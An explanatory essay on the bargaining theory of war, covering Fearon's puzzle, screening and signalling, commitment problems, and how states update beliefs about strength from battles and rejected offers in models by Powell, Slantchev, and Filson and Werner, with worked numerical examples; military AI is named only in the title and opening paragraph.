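# How fighting reveals military strength while states bargain, and what it could reveal about military AI

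## Why would two states fight over something they could divide?

Intrawar bargaining models describe war mathematically, as a process in which two sides keep exchanging offers while they fight. Each side starts out unsure how strong the other is. Battles give it reason to revise its estimate, as do the offers the other side rejects. The models belong to the bargaining theory of war in political science. Armed forces now draw part of their strength from artificial intelligence, including systems that no outsider has seen, so the question of how states learn each other's strength extends to AI.

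The theory took shape in the 1990s. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) recounts that, until then, scholars mostly explained a war by what the attacker wanted, such as land, markets or status. But states with conflicting interests usually stay at peace, so motive alone cannot explain war. Standard textbooks now present war as a failure of bargaining that leaves both sides worse off than some agreement would have.

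### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995) gave the puzzle its usual form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War costs lives and money, so both sides would have done better to adopt the eventual settlement at the start and skip the fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two governments from finding a deal that both preferred to fighting. It is not enough to show that a government expected to gain more from war than it would lose.

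Suppose that sides A and B dispute a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 10 from the fighting itself. Let *p* be B's probability of winning. War is then worth 100*p* − 10 to B, so B will refuse any smaller share. War is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10 to A, so A will concede up to 100*p* + 10 rather than fight. Any share between those limits leaves both sides better off than war, and political scientists call these divisions the bargaining range. The range is 20 wide, the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, whatever the balance of strength. Even if B had no chance of winning, it could hope for some share, because A would save 10 by not fighting. Slantchev (2014) likewise argues in *Rationalist Theories of War* that states sure to lose can still inflict losses on the winner.

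The result needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it, and leaders must not enjoy gambling with their states. The prize must also be divisible, which a throne or a holy site may not be. Fearon argued that states can usually get around this by adding money to the deal, linking the dispute to another one, or taking turns, and that when they cannot, the obstacle tends to lie in domestic politics. Powell (2006) argued that war over an indivisible prize is a case of states being unable to make binding promises, rather than a war with a separate cause.

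### An opponent who may be weak or strong

Now suppose only B knows how strong it is. B may be weak, with a 0.4 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. Game theorists call each possible version of B a *type*, and they call B's knowledge of its own type *private information*.

| | Weak B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|
| B's probability of winning | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Value of war to B | 30 | 60 |
| Value of war to A | 50 | 20 |
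| Bargaining range (B's share) | 30 to 50 | 60 to 80 |

The two ranges do not overlap because the two types differ by 30 points in what they can expect to win, while the costs of war total only 20. A strong B would fight rather than accept 40, which is a fair share for a weak one. Either type would accept 60, but if B were weak, A would keep only 40 when it could expect 50 from fighting. Slantchev, who draws the same picture, points out that types close to each other in strength have overlapping ranges and can always settle. An untested technology that might prove decisive in battle moves the ranges apart.

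Let A make a single offer, which B either accepts or answers with war, and assume that B accepts when the offer exactly equals what war is worth to it. Only two offers deserve A's attention. If A offers 60, both types accept and A keeps 40. If it offers 30, a weak B accepts and A keeps 70, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 20. (Anything between 30 and 60 overpays a weak B and still fails to satisfy a strong one.) Writing *q* for the probability that B is weak, as A sees it, the offer of 30 brings A on average

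70*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 50*q*,

which is more than 40 whenever *q* is above 0.4. At even odds A expects 45 from the low offer and 40 from the high one. It therefore offers 30, in the knowledge that war will follow half the time.

Neither state in this example has miscalculated. Fearon proved a more general version, in which the opponent's costs of war can take many values. In that version, a larger demand gains a state more if the opponent gives way, but also makes war more likely. Unless the state's own costs of war are high, its best demand carries some risk of war. Making an offer that a weak type accepts and a strong type refuses is called *screening*, because B's answer reveals its type.

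In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey made disagreement about strength central to explaining why states fight. He wrote that "War itself is a dispute about measurements", a line Kirkus Reviews quoted that year, and argued that peace comes when the combatants roughly agree on their relative strength. According to a later review for the Hoover Institution, his evidence came from some three centuries of wars, which leaders typically began optimistically. Blainey also found that a clear preponderance of power kept the peace better than an even balance did, as one would expect if states fight when the likely winner is in doubt.

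Suppose B is also unsure of its own strength, and thinks itself strong with probability *b* while A thinks B strong with probability *a*. B then insists on at least 30 + 30*b*, and A will concede at most 50 + 30*a*. If *b* exceeds *a* by more than two thirds, no division satisfies both. In Slantchev's general version of this condition, the difference in beliefs, multiplied by the difference in strength between the types, must exceed the combined costs of war. This condition is demanding, and the single-offer example shows that war can happen without it. When B knows that it is strong and A puts the chance of a weak B at one half, A would rather concede 60 than face a certain war. A still offers only 30, which a weak B would accept, because it does not want to concede more than it must.

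### Capability and resolve

So far A has been unsure about B's *capability*, meaning whatever determines B's chance of winning. A might instead be unsure about B's *resolve*, meaning the losses B will accept for what is at stake. Fearon corrected Blainey by pointing out that uncertainty about resolve can cause a war even between states that agree completely about their relative strength.

In a variant of the example, suppose everyone knows that B's chance of winning is 0.4, but A doesn't know whether B values its losses from war at 10 or 30. B will accept no less than 30 if it is resolute (losses of 10) and no less than 10 if it is irresolute (losses of 30). War is worth 50 to A in either case, so giving B any share from 30 to 50 would be acceptable to both states, whether or not B is resolute. But A will offer only 10, which a resolute B would reject, if it thinks the probability that B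 is irresolute is above one half. If A is wrong about B's resolve, it is wrong only about what share B will accept, whereas if it is wrong about B's capability, it is also wrong about what it would get by fighting.

Fearon's example of a state misjudging another's resolve is July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but such warnings did little to change minds in Berlin.

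### Why B cannot simply tell A

Even though war is destructive, A cannot rely on B to reveal its true strength, because a weak B has reason to claim that it is strong. If A believed the claim, it would offer 60 instead of 30, so every weak B would make the claim and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon showed that when B can make any claim without penalty, A makes the same demand whatever B says (so long as A does not choose among demands at random), and the risk of war does not change. His first explanation for war therefore requires both private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Private information alone would not be enough, because the two governments could tell each other what they know.

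A strong side may also have reason not to reveal its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. It was willing to compromise, but Russia repeatedly refused. Russia would not have believed Japanese claims about the quality of their troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

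Slantchev describes a similar case in Korea in 1950. American officials looked for signs that China would intervene, found none, and sent their forces north across the 38th parallel. China then secretly sent more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them by night. Showing these troops openly beforehand might have kept the Americans out, but it might also have let the American air force destroy them, so Chinese leaders chose a surprise attack.

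Fearon himself doubted that hidden capability is a common cause of war, although these cases make it look like one. If it were common, a government that met unexpected firmness in a crisis should conclude that its opponent was stronger than it had thought, and lower its estimate of its own chances of victory. He knew of no clear case of this in the diplomatic record, although governments often revise their views of an opponent's *resolve*. He suspected that many disagreements about strength arise because analysts reason differently from the same facts, which a theory of fully rational states leaves out. Thirty years later, Lake and Wan still list the rationality of decision-makers as the major challenge to the theory.

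A strong B cannot prove its strength just by claiming it, because a weak B could make the same claim. It can instead try *signalling*, which means taking a costly step that a weaker type would not take. Mobilising troops, building weapons or stationing forces abroad can serve as signals, provided that a weak B would lose more by taking the step than it could gain by appearing strong.

The conditions for a convincing demonstration of strength can be narrow. Suppose that A and B settle in the middle of the range once both know B's type, at 40 for a weak B and 70 for a strong one. A weak B then gains 30 by passing for strong, so a demonstration is sure to convince A only if a weak B would lose more than 30 by making it. A strong B can get 60 by fighting, so it will give up less than 10 to make the same demonstration. If A can hold a strong B down to 60, as in the single-offer version, a strong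 B gains nothing from the demonstration. Fearon added that the most convincing signals often work by creating a real danger of war, so signalling does not remove the risk and can even raise it.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other explanation, the *commitment problem*, applies even when two states know everything about each other. They may see a deal that both prefer to war and still fight, because at least one of them would have reason to break the deal later and no court or police force could stop it.

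An advantage to striking first can leave two states with no division that both prefer to attacking. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 100, war costs each of them 10, and whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Attacking first is then worth 55 to each state, so each needs at least 55 to stay at peace, and the prize is too small to give both that much. In general, no division is safe when the advantage of moving first is greater than the combined costs of war. Fearon did not think that governments often face such a stark choice, and he noted that even in 1914 leaders did not reason this way. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of divisions both sides prefer to war, which makes private information more dangerous.

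Territory can create the same problem when holding it makes a state stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he would use the improved position to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A state that expects to grow weaker may likewise attack early, because its rival cannot credibly promise to limit its demands once it becomes the stronger side. Better knowledge of the other side's strength would not remove any of these dangers.

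### From a single lottery to a process

The arithmetic above treats war as a lottery in which, once bargaining fails, a single draw decides who takes the prize. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, objected that nearly all real wars end because the two sides agree to stop while both could still fight on. If they can agree in the end, a theory of war has to explain why they had to fight first, and a model in which bargaining stops when fighting starts cannot explain this.

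Wagner argues that the lottery, read as a fight to the finish, describes a very rare kind of war. Treating it as shorthand for whatever the two sides expect of the war, including the settlement that ends it, would make it empty, because it does not say where those expectations come from. Wikisum's *Wagner*, a student summary of the article, quotes his argument at length.

In the example, A offers 30 and B refuses. Only a strong B would refuse, so A now knows which type it faces, and both sides can see that any share between 60 and 80 would be better than fighting. But in the lottery model, they must still fight to the end.

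Wagner's alternative was a *costly-process model*, in which fighting takes time and causes losses in each period, while the two sides keep exchanging offers. He took from Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, the distinction between absolute war, fought until one side is disarmed, and the limited wars that states usually fight. On this view, the two sides disagree about how an absolute war would end, and limited fighting is "an experiment that allows states to test competing hypotheses" about it. Blainey had similarly called war the "most reliable and most objective test" of who is stronger. Wagner's contribution was to treat the test as part of the negotiation, so that fighting can stop as soon as the two sides have learned enough to settle.

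If bargaining can continue after a refusal, and B knows that A will immediately raise its offer from 30 to 60, even a weak B will refuse 30, so A learns nothing about B's strength from the refusal. A can learn from a refusal only if holding out is worse for a weak B than for a strong one. In a war, holding out means continuing to fight, and a weak B is more likely to lose the battles.

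## How much can one battle teach about relative strength?

We set offers aside for now and assume that A learns about B only by fighting it. Either a weak or a strong B could win or lose a given battle, so A cannot tell from a single result which one it faces. The result can only make one of them more probable. The size of that change depends on how much the chance of that result differs between a weak B and a strong B.

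### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If A thinks B strong with probability 0.25 and weak with probability 0.75, its odds that B is strong are 0.25/0.75, or one to three. After any event,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if B is strong ÷ probability of the event if B is weak).

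The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 raises A's odds that B is strong, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the ratio is exactly 1, A learns nothing about B's strength, even if the event is dramatic.

Suppose a strong B wins 60 percent of its battles against A and a weak B wins 40 percent. A victory for B then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a defeat has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. One victory and one defeat cancel out, so A only needs to track B's lead, which is its victories minus its defeats.

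A victory and a defeat cancel only because the two percentages add up to 100. If a strong B won 90 percent of its battles and a weak B won 60 percent, a victory would still multiply the odds that B is strong by 1.5, but a defeat would divide them by four, and B would need four victories to make up for it. A would learn much more from beating B than from losing to it, because even a weak B usually wins.

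Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, gives the calculation for three types: weak, moderately strong and very strong. Let *p* be A's chance of winning a battle against a given type. After A has won *v* battles out of *n*, it multiplies its original probability for that type by

*p*^*v* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *v*),

and then rescales the three results so that they add up to one. Say A would win 70, 50 or 30 percent of battles against the three types, thinks them equally likely, and wins two battles out of three. Its probabilities become 0.44 for weak, 0.37 for moderately strong and 0.19 for very strong. The order of the victories makes no difference. Nor can A ever rule out a type from battles alone, because every type had some chance of producing the results it saw.

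### A lead of four battles

In the single-offer example, A's best offer was 30 if it thought the probability that B was weak was above 0.4, and 60 otherwise. A strong B would refuse 30. Now suppose A starts with a probability of 0.75 that B is weak, and fights some engagements before making its one offer. Suppose also that these engagements are too small to change either side's chance of winning the war.

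| B's lead in battles | A's odds that B is strong | A's belief that B is weak | A's best offer | Chance of refusal, as A sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 30 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.47 | 30 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 0.37 | 60 | 0 |

B needs a lead of four wins before A raises its offer. A strong B wins 60 percent of battles and loses 40 percent, so its lead grows by an average of 0.2 per battle and takes an average of 20 battles to reach four. Half the time it gets there by the twelfth battle, but in about 30 percent of cases it needs more than 20. A weak B that could fight indefinitely would have about a one in five chance of reaching the same lead at some point. A would then concede 60 to an opponent that would have taken 30.

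Twenty battles is a lot by historical standards. The *Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)* (Min 2021) records 1,708 battles in 97 wars between states, or about 18 per war. A few very large wars may account for many of those battles, in which case most wars had even fewer to learn from.

The number of battles falls quickly when the types differ more:

| Battles won by a strong B | Battles won by a weak B | Likelihood ratio of a victory | Lead needed | Average number of battles if B is strong |
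|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 1.22 | 8 | 80 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 4 | 20 |
| 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 | 1.25 |

In the first three rows, doubling the gap between the types cuts the number of battles to a quarter, because each victory counts for more and a strong B builds up its lead faster.

Later battles usually teach less than earlier ones. Each victory multiplies the odds that the winner is the stronger side by the same factor, but a factor of 1.5 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.60 and a probability of 0.95 only to 0.97. In *Conflict as a Part of the Bargaining Process*, Sánchez-Pagés (2009) concludes that if battles cause losses, there must come a point after which the information from another limited battle no longer justifies fighting it.

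### When better information makes war more likely

In the example, B's first three victories raise the chance that it refuses A's offer from 25 to 53 percent, and the fourth reduces that chance to zero. After three defeats, A has good reason to think B may be strong, but a low offer still gives A a slightly better result on average, so A takes a larger risk of refusal than it did when it knew less. A is also less sure which type it faces, because it started out fairly confident that B was weak and the defeats were evidence against that.

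In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) proved that this can happen under more general conditions. In his model, A's chance of winning the war can be anything from 0 to 1, and A initially thinks all values equally likely. A receives noisy signals, each of which is good news with a probability equal to A's true chance of winning, and then makes a single offer. If *c* is the two sides' combined costs of war as a share of the prize, the probability of war without any signal is 1 − *c*. After one piece of bad news it is 1 − 4*c*² (for *c* below one half), which is higher whenever *c* is less than a quarter. A offers more after bad news, but not enough to offset the greater likelihood that B is strong.

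With combined costs of 20 and a prize of 100, as in the example, bad news raises the risk of war from 80 to 84 percent and good news lowers it to 67 percent. A is equally likely to receive either, so one signal lowers the risk on average. But Fey found that for any fixed number of signals *k*, costs can be low enough that the signals have at least a *k*/(*k* + 1) chance of raising the risk of war. For any given costs, however, the risk falls to zero as the number of signals grows without limit.

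### Learning from survival

A may also learn from the fact that B is still fighting. In a 2001 model by Powell, which Slantchev discusses, each round of fighting may cause either state to collapse. Let *k* be the risk that a strong B collapses in a round, and *k*′ the larger risk that a weak B does. If B survives *r* rounds, A's odds that it is strong are multiplied by

((1 − *k*)/(1 − *k*′))^*r*.

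If each round carries a 2 percent risk for a strong B and a 10 percent risk for a weak B, each round B survives multiplies the odds that it is strong by about 1.09. A would then offer 60 only after 18 rounds. A strong B has a 70 percent chance of lasting that long, and a weak B has a 15 percent chance.

B's continued survival can only make A more pessimistic, while winning a battle can make A more hopeful again. B's collapse would be strong evidence that B was weak, but it would also end the war, leaving nothing to negotiate.

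### Skirmishes and battles

The engagements in the example change only what A believes. Fey calls such fights skirmishes and distinguishes them from battles that also change a side's chance of winning the war. His signals can also come from sources other than fighting the opponent. For example, European governments sent officers to watch the American Civil War, and observers took the air battles over Lebanon in 1982 as evidence of how American aircraft compared with Soviet ones.

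Sánchez-Pagés models Clausewitz's distinction between absolute and limited war as a choice. The two sides can fight an "Absolute Conflict", which ends the game, or a "Battle", after which they can keep bargaining.

In Slantchev's model, each battle reveals information about relative strength and also changes the military position. Two sides, A and B, fight over a fixed number of objectives, one per battle, and a side that holds them all wins the war. If there are ten objectives and each side starts with five, a strong B that wins 60 percent of battles would win a war fought to the finish 88 percent of the time, while a weak B that wins 40 percent of battles would win it 12 percent of the time. If A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that B is weak, it puts B's overall chance of winning at 31 percent.

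Suppose B wins four more battles than it loses. If those were skirmishes, A would raise its estimate of B's chance of winning the war to 60 percent, purely because it now thinks B is probably strong. If they were battles for objectives, B would also hold nine of the ten objectives, and A's estimate would be 87 percent. Even a weak B would win from that position about two times out of three. By the time A has learned enough to concede what a strong B could originally have demanded, A's position may be so bad that it has to concede far more.

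Small differences in strength also add up over a long war. In the earlier example, A needs about 80 battles to tell a strong B that wins 55 percent of battles from a weak B that wins 45 percent. But in a fight to the finish over ten objectives, the strong B would win 73 percent of the time and the weak B 27 percent. So a difference that A can hardly detect from one battle to the next may be large enough to prevent a settlement.

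To check whether his result holds for battles as well as skirmishes, Fey let each defeat reduce the loser's chance of victory by a fixed proportion. Bad news can still raise the risk of war, but over a narrower range of costs.

### Forts, and sides that start from different beliefs

So far, only B has known how strong B is. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, start instead from two states that disagree about who would win a war fought to a decisive end. The war moves back and forth as the states capture and lose forts. Both states see the same battles, and their estimates of who would win converge over time.

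In the variant where B is unsure of its own strength, no division satisfied both sides if B's probability that it was strong exceeded A's by more than two thirds. Suppose A puts that probability at 0.1 and B at 0.9. Every skirmish multiplies both sides' odds by the same factor, so B's odds stay 81 times as high as A's, but the probabilities draw closer as one side builds a lead. Once either side has won four more skirmishes than the other, the gap falls to 0.62 and a bargaining range opens. This takes about 13 skirmishes on average if B really is strong. If B is the one ahead, A then thinks B is strong with probability 0.36, and B thinks so with probability 0.98. They still disagree widely, but the costs of war are now large enough that both prefer some division to fighting.

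Smith and Stam also found that a dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, as one would expect if a long war leaves less to disagree about. If the two states do fight again, the longer and costlier the previous war was, the shorter the new one tends to be.

Many game theorists object to assuming that states start with different beliefs. They usually assume a *common prior*, meaning that rational players with the same information would hold the same beliefs, so any disagreement must come from private information. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, argued that a theory in which states fight because they started with different beliefs explains little more than one in which they fight because they like to. If the beliefs differ because of education or experience, the states have different information, which a model with a common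 prior can already represent.

Fey and Ramsay also showed that a new fact can make two sides' beliefs diverge even when they share a common prior. In one of their examples there are six equally likely possibilities, and A would win a war in the first two. A's private information narrows the six to the second, fifth and sixth, while B's narrows them to the second, third and fifth, so both put A's chance of winning at one third. Then both learn that the third possibility is false. A had already excluded it and stays at one third, but B is left with two possibilities and moves to one half. They now disagree, although enough further news would remove the disagreement.

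Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, replied that their approach was a useful way to study how rational actors who disagree might settle during a war. Governments might disagree for many reasons. Sánchez-Pagés, in *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information*, points out that advisers tend to pass on good news, that leaders make mistakes when they have too much information to process, and that racial stereotypes seem to have contributed to Russian optimism in 1904. He does not think such disagreements always make the two sides irrational.

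The choice of assumption matters most for how A should interpret B's confidence. With a common prior, A has to treat B's willingness to fight as a sign that B may know something A doesn't. If the two sides started from different beliefs, A can attribute B's confidence to error and learn only from the forts. Slantchev called the players in an earlier version of Smith and Stam's model nonrational and noted that they ignore everything except what happens on the battlefield.

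### The fog of war

These calculations assume that A always knows who won each battle. Suppose instead that A misreads one result in ten, and knows that it does. A strong B then appears to win 58 percent of battles and a weak B 42 percent. The likelihood ratio of an apparent victory falls from 1.5 to 1.38, and a strong B needs about 31 battles on average, instead of 20, to persuade A to offer 60. If A misreads one result in five, the average rises to 58 battles.

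Soldiers call this confusion the fog of war, and some of it remains after the war ends. *Words of War*, Min's book on wartime negotiation, reports that historians' casualty estimates range from 7,000 to 16,000 for Tuyutí, a battle in Paraguay's war against its neighbours in the 1860s, and from 100,000 to 500,000 for Manila in 1945. Min therefore prefers to measure a war's progress by who gained or lost a hill, a fort or a city. Control of a city is easier to establish than the number of dead, but it doesn't show how much the winner lost in taking the city, which may be a better guide to whether it could win again.

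Multiplying likelihood ratios is also valid only if the battles are independent tests of strength. If B wins five times because it has broken one of A's codes, its wins are mainly evidence about the code, and its advantage may vanish when A changes it. If A counts those defeats as five independent pieces of evidence, it will overestimate B's strength.

Slantchev criticises Wagner for relying too heavily on what battles reveal. He thinks a state may learn less from the fighting itself than from its opponent's willingness to endure it.

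## How do offers and battles together lead to a settlement?

During a war, a side that rejects an offer must get through more fighting before it can receive a better one. A weak B is less likely to get through that fighting, so it has more reason to settle early.

### Accept now, or fight on for a better offer

In a two-round version of the example, the prize is again worth 100. A makes an offer, and if B refuses, they fight one round and each side loses 5. A weak B has a 0.2 chance of collapsing in that round, and a strong B has a 0.05 chance. A never collapses, which keeps the arithmetic short. If B collapses, A takes the whole prize. If B survives, A makes a second and last offer.

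Assume too that A makes its last offer large enough to be sure of acceptance, because another refusal would start a fight to the finish that A does not want to risk. Such a fight is worth 30 to a weak B and 60 to a strong one, as before, so A's last offer is 60 unless it knows that B is weak. If B expects an offer of 60 after the fighting, refusing A's first offer is worth

0.8 × 60 − 5 = 43 to a weak B, and

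0.95 × 60 − 5 = 52 to a strong B.

If A first offers 43, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights on. A then knows that B is strong, and if B survives the round, A offers 60.

A could have avoided all fighting by opening with 52, which both types would accept, and keeping 48. If A opens with 43, it keeps 57 against a weak B. A strong B would reject 43, leaving A with an expected 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 40 − 5 = 38. If *q* is again A's belief that B is weak, opening with 43 is worth 38 + 19*q* to A, which is more than 48 when *q* is above about 0.53. At a belief of 0.75, A therefore opens with 43 and accepts a one in four chance of a round of fighting.

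The outcome depends heavily on the assumption about A's last offer. Suppose A is willing to risk a fight to the finish. As in the single-offer example, it will make a last offer of 30 if it still puts the chance that B is weak above 0.4. A weak B that expects only 30 later would accept 0.8 × 30 − 5 = 19 now. But if every weak B accepted 19, a refusal would prove that B was strong, and A would raise its offer to 60. A weak B would then do better by refusing.

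A refusal proves that B is strong only when no weak B would bluff, and in the solution a weak B bluffs some of the time. If A initially puts the chance of a weak B at 0.75, a weak B refuses the offer of 19 about one time in four. After a refusal and a round of fighting that B survives, A puts the chance of a weak B at exactly 0.4, where offers of 30 and 60 are equally good for A. A then offers 30, and a strong B fights to the finish.

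### Three models of a war with offers

Researchers developed this idea into a fuller account of war in three models. Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner published the first in 2002 as *A Bargaining Model of War and Peace*. Slantchev's 2003 model is the one with military objectives described above. Powell's 2004 article, *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, presents the later version of his model of states that may collapse.

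| | Filson and Werner | Powell | Slantchev |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A does not know | B's chance of winning a battle | B's costs, or B's capability | B's chance of winning a battle |
| Possible types of B | Two | A continuum | Three |
| Who makes offers | A only | A only | A and B in turn |
| What can follow a refusal | A battle that uses up resources | A round in which either side may collapse | A battle for one objective |
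| How play ends without a deal | One side runs short of resources | One side collapses | One side takes every objective |

In Filson and Werner's model, the attacker, A, does not know how good the defender is at winning battles. It makes an offer, and if the defender refuses, they fight. According to Slantchev's description of the rules in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model* (2002), a state whose resources fall below a certain level is defeated and loses its benefits. Otherwise the attacker revises its beliefs and makes another offer. Filson and Werner solved the case in which resources are so limited that the war can last at most two battles. In their account, a war can begin because the attacker underestimates the defender, which then fights to show that it need not concede so much.

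Limited resources mean that a battle can lower what B will accept even as it shows A that B is strong. As an illustration, suppose that A is beaten once it loses a battle, while B can afford to lose one but not two. Each battle costs B 5, and a strong B wins 60 percent of battles while a weak B wins 40 percent. The least that each type would accept instead of fighting to the finish is then:

| | Before any battle | After B loses the first battle |
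|---|---|---|
| Weak B | 56 | 35 |
| Strong B | 77 | 55 |

A strong B that has lost one battle will settle for less than a weak B would have accepted before the war. If a strong B refused an early offer in order to prove its strength and then lost a battle through bad luck, it may get a worse deal even if it has completely convinced A that it is strong.

Limiting the model to two battles makes it easy to solve but rules out long wars by assumption. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, Filson and Werner (2007) acknowledged that their earlier work had focused on simple environments and that a theory of shifting power would need more dynamic structure.

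Powell's model has no fixed limit on the number of rounds. After B refuses an offer, either state can attack. If either does, both suffer losses and risk collapse. When the states know everything about each other, they settle at once. The terms depend on how much one of them would gain from fighting to the finish compared with the status quo.

When A lacks information, it starts with a low offer and raises it. B may be any of a continuum of types, so each offer divides the types that accept it from those that hold out. The two-round arithmetic shows where the line falls. If the next offer is *y*, a round costs B an amount *c*, and B's risk of collapse in the round is *k*, then B accepts any current offer of at least

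(1 − *k*)*y* − *c*.

If the next offer is 60 and a round costs B 5, an offer of 43 now satisfies every B whose risk of collapse is at least 20 percent, and an offer of 48 satisfies every B whose risk is at least about 12 percent. The same formula works when A knows the risk but not the cost. With the same next offer and a risk of 10 percent, an offer of 43 satisfies every B for which a round costs at least 11. In both cases, the types of B with the least to gain from holding out settle first, while the toughest settle last and get the best terms.

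### Offers that come faster than battles

In these examples every refusal leads to fighting. But governments can usually exchange proposals faster than they can prepare a battle, so A may have time to make several offers before any fighting starts. Powell found that the results differ greatly depending on whether A is unsure of B's costs or of B's capability.

In the earlier example about resolve, A did not know whether B would insist on 30 or accept as little as 10. If A can make only one offer, it might gamble on 10. But if A can quickly make another, B knows that A will go up to 30, because A would rather keep 70 than fight a war worth 50 to it. Even an irresolute B will therefore compare A's first offer with the 30 it could get a little later. If A makes one offer a month and an irresolute B loses 8 by waiting a month, B will accept 22 immediately. If A makes an offer every day and B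 loses about 0.3 by waiting a day, B will hold out for about 29.7. A then gains almost nothing by opening low, so the two sides settle near 30 before any battle.

Economists call this result the *Coase conjecture*. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling something durable, such as land, cannot keep its price high, because buyers will wait for the price cut they expect. If the seller can cut its price very quickly, the price falls almost at once. Fearon (2021) explains that the side making offers in a war has a similar problem, because it cannot promise not to improve a rejected offer a moment later. It therefore loses the ability to screen, and the two sides settle quickly on terms close to those the toughest type would demand. The expected length of the war shrinks as the time between offers shrinks. On this account, private information about costs cannot by itself explain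 much fighting.

Uncertainty about capability leads to a different result, because A may prefer fighting to offering every B what a strong B would demand. In the original example, a strong B demands 60, leaving A with 40. War is worth 50 to A against a weak B and 20 against a strong one. If A thinks the chance that B is weak is 0.75, its expected value from fighting is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 20 = 42.5, so it would rather fight than offer 60.

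Making offers very quickly does not help A learn more about B, because a weak B will wait for any better offer that A would make to a strong one. To be certain of avoiding a battle, A would have to give both types nearly the same amount, about 60. A will do this only if it puts the probability that B is weak at two thirds or less, and then it may as well offer 60 immediately. If A puts the probability higher, there must be some chance of a battle.

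Powell likewise finds that when A is unsure of B's capability, there is some chance of fighting unless A's first offer satisfies the strongest type of B, however fast the offers come. A battle can reveal B's capability when a quick refusal cannot, because fighting is riskier for a weak B than for a strong one. The comparison assumes that offers can come much faster than battles. A government that needs weeks to get allies or a parliament to approve new terms may fight even when it is unsure only of its opponent's costs.

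### When both sides make offers

In Filson and Werner's model and in Powell's, B can reply to offers but not make them. In Slantchev's, the two sides take turns making offers. A proposes a division, and if B refuses, they fight a battle for one objective. Then B proposes, and if A refuses, they fight another. Both sides discount the future, meaning they value a benefit less the longer they wait for it.

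When both sides know how strong B is, the first proposal ends the war before it starts. The proposer offers exactly enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting and fighting one battle in order to make its own proposal. Let *k* be the number of objectives A holds, *p* its chance of winning the next battle, and *y*(*k*) the share B would get if it were B's turn to propose. If *b* is what B receives in a period of fighting and δ is the weight it puts on the next period, A must offer B

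(1 − δ)*b* + δ[*p* × *y*(*k* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *y*(*k* − 1)].

Slantchev's later numerical example shows the size of these shares. On a scale where the prize is 100, A holds six of ten objectives, a strong B wins 85 percent of battles, and B receives 5 in a period of fighting. The published figures imply that δ is about 0.9. On its own turn, B would get 70 if A then held seven objectives and 76 if A held five. A must therefore offer 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.15 × 70 + 0.85 × 76), or about 68.

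Slantchev concludes that chance on the battlefield does not by itself explain why wars continue. In the model, two sides without private information can settle at any military position. The winner raises its demands after each victory, which people often blame for the failure of peace talks, but Slantchev found that the wish to avoid further losses always outweighs this effect.

In the model, fighting occurs only when A does not know B's type. In the same example, suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is strong and a 90 percent chance that B is a weaker type that wins only 25 percent of battles. On its turn, A can concede 68, which either type accepts, and keep 32. Or it can offer 65, which only the weaker type accepts. The lower offer leaves A with 34 on average, so A makes it. A gains little from the lower offer because the weaker type could refuse, fight one battle, and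 then demand what A would give a strong B.

The 2003 article went further and claimed that B would reveal which of the three types it was through its own proposals. Under the article's Proposition 2, if both sides are patient enough, only a weak B accepts A's first offer. After a battle, a moderately strong B makes a proposal that A accepts, while a very strong B deliberately demands too much. After a second battle, A makes an offer that a very strong B accepts. The war would last just long enough for A to learn B's type.

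In 2006 Slantchev published a correction after Yoji Sekiya pointed out a mistake in the proof. Only a moderately strong B would make an acceptable proposal, so when B makes one, A should conclude that B is moderately strong. In the original calculation, A still thought B might be very strong, and therefore accepted too little.

In the numerical example with the same two types, B proposes while A holds six objectives. Under the original formula, the weaker type would get about 68 from a proposal that A accepts. Under the corrected formula, it gets 26, because A learns from the proposal that it is facing the weaker type. If the weaker type instead demands the entire prize, fights the battle that follows, and accepts A's next offer, it can expect 56. It therefore copies the strong type's impossible demand rather than identifying itself.

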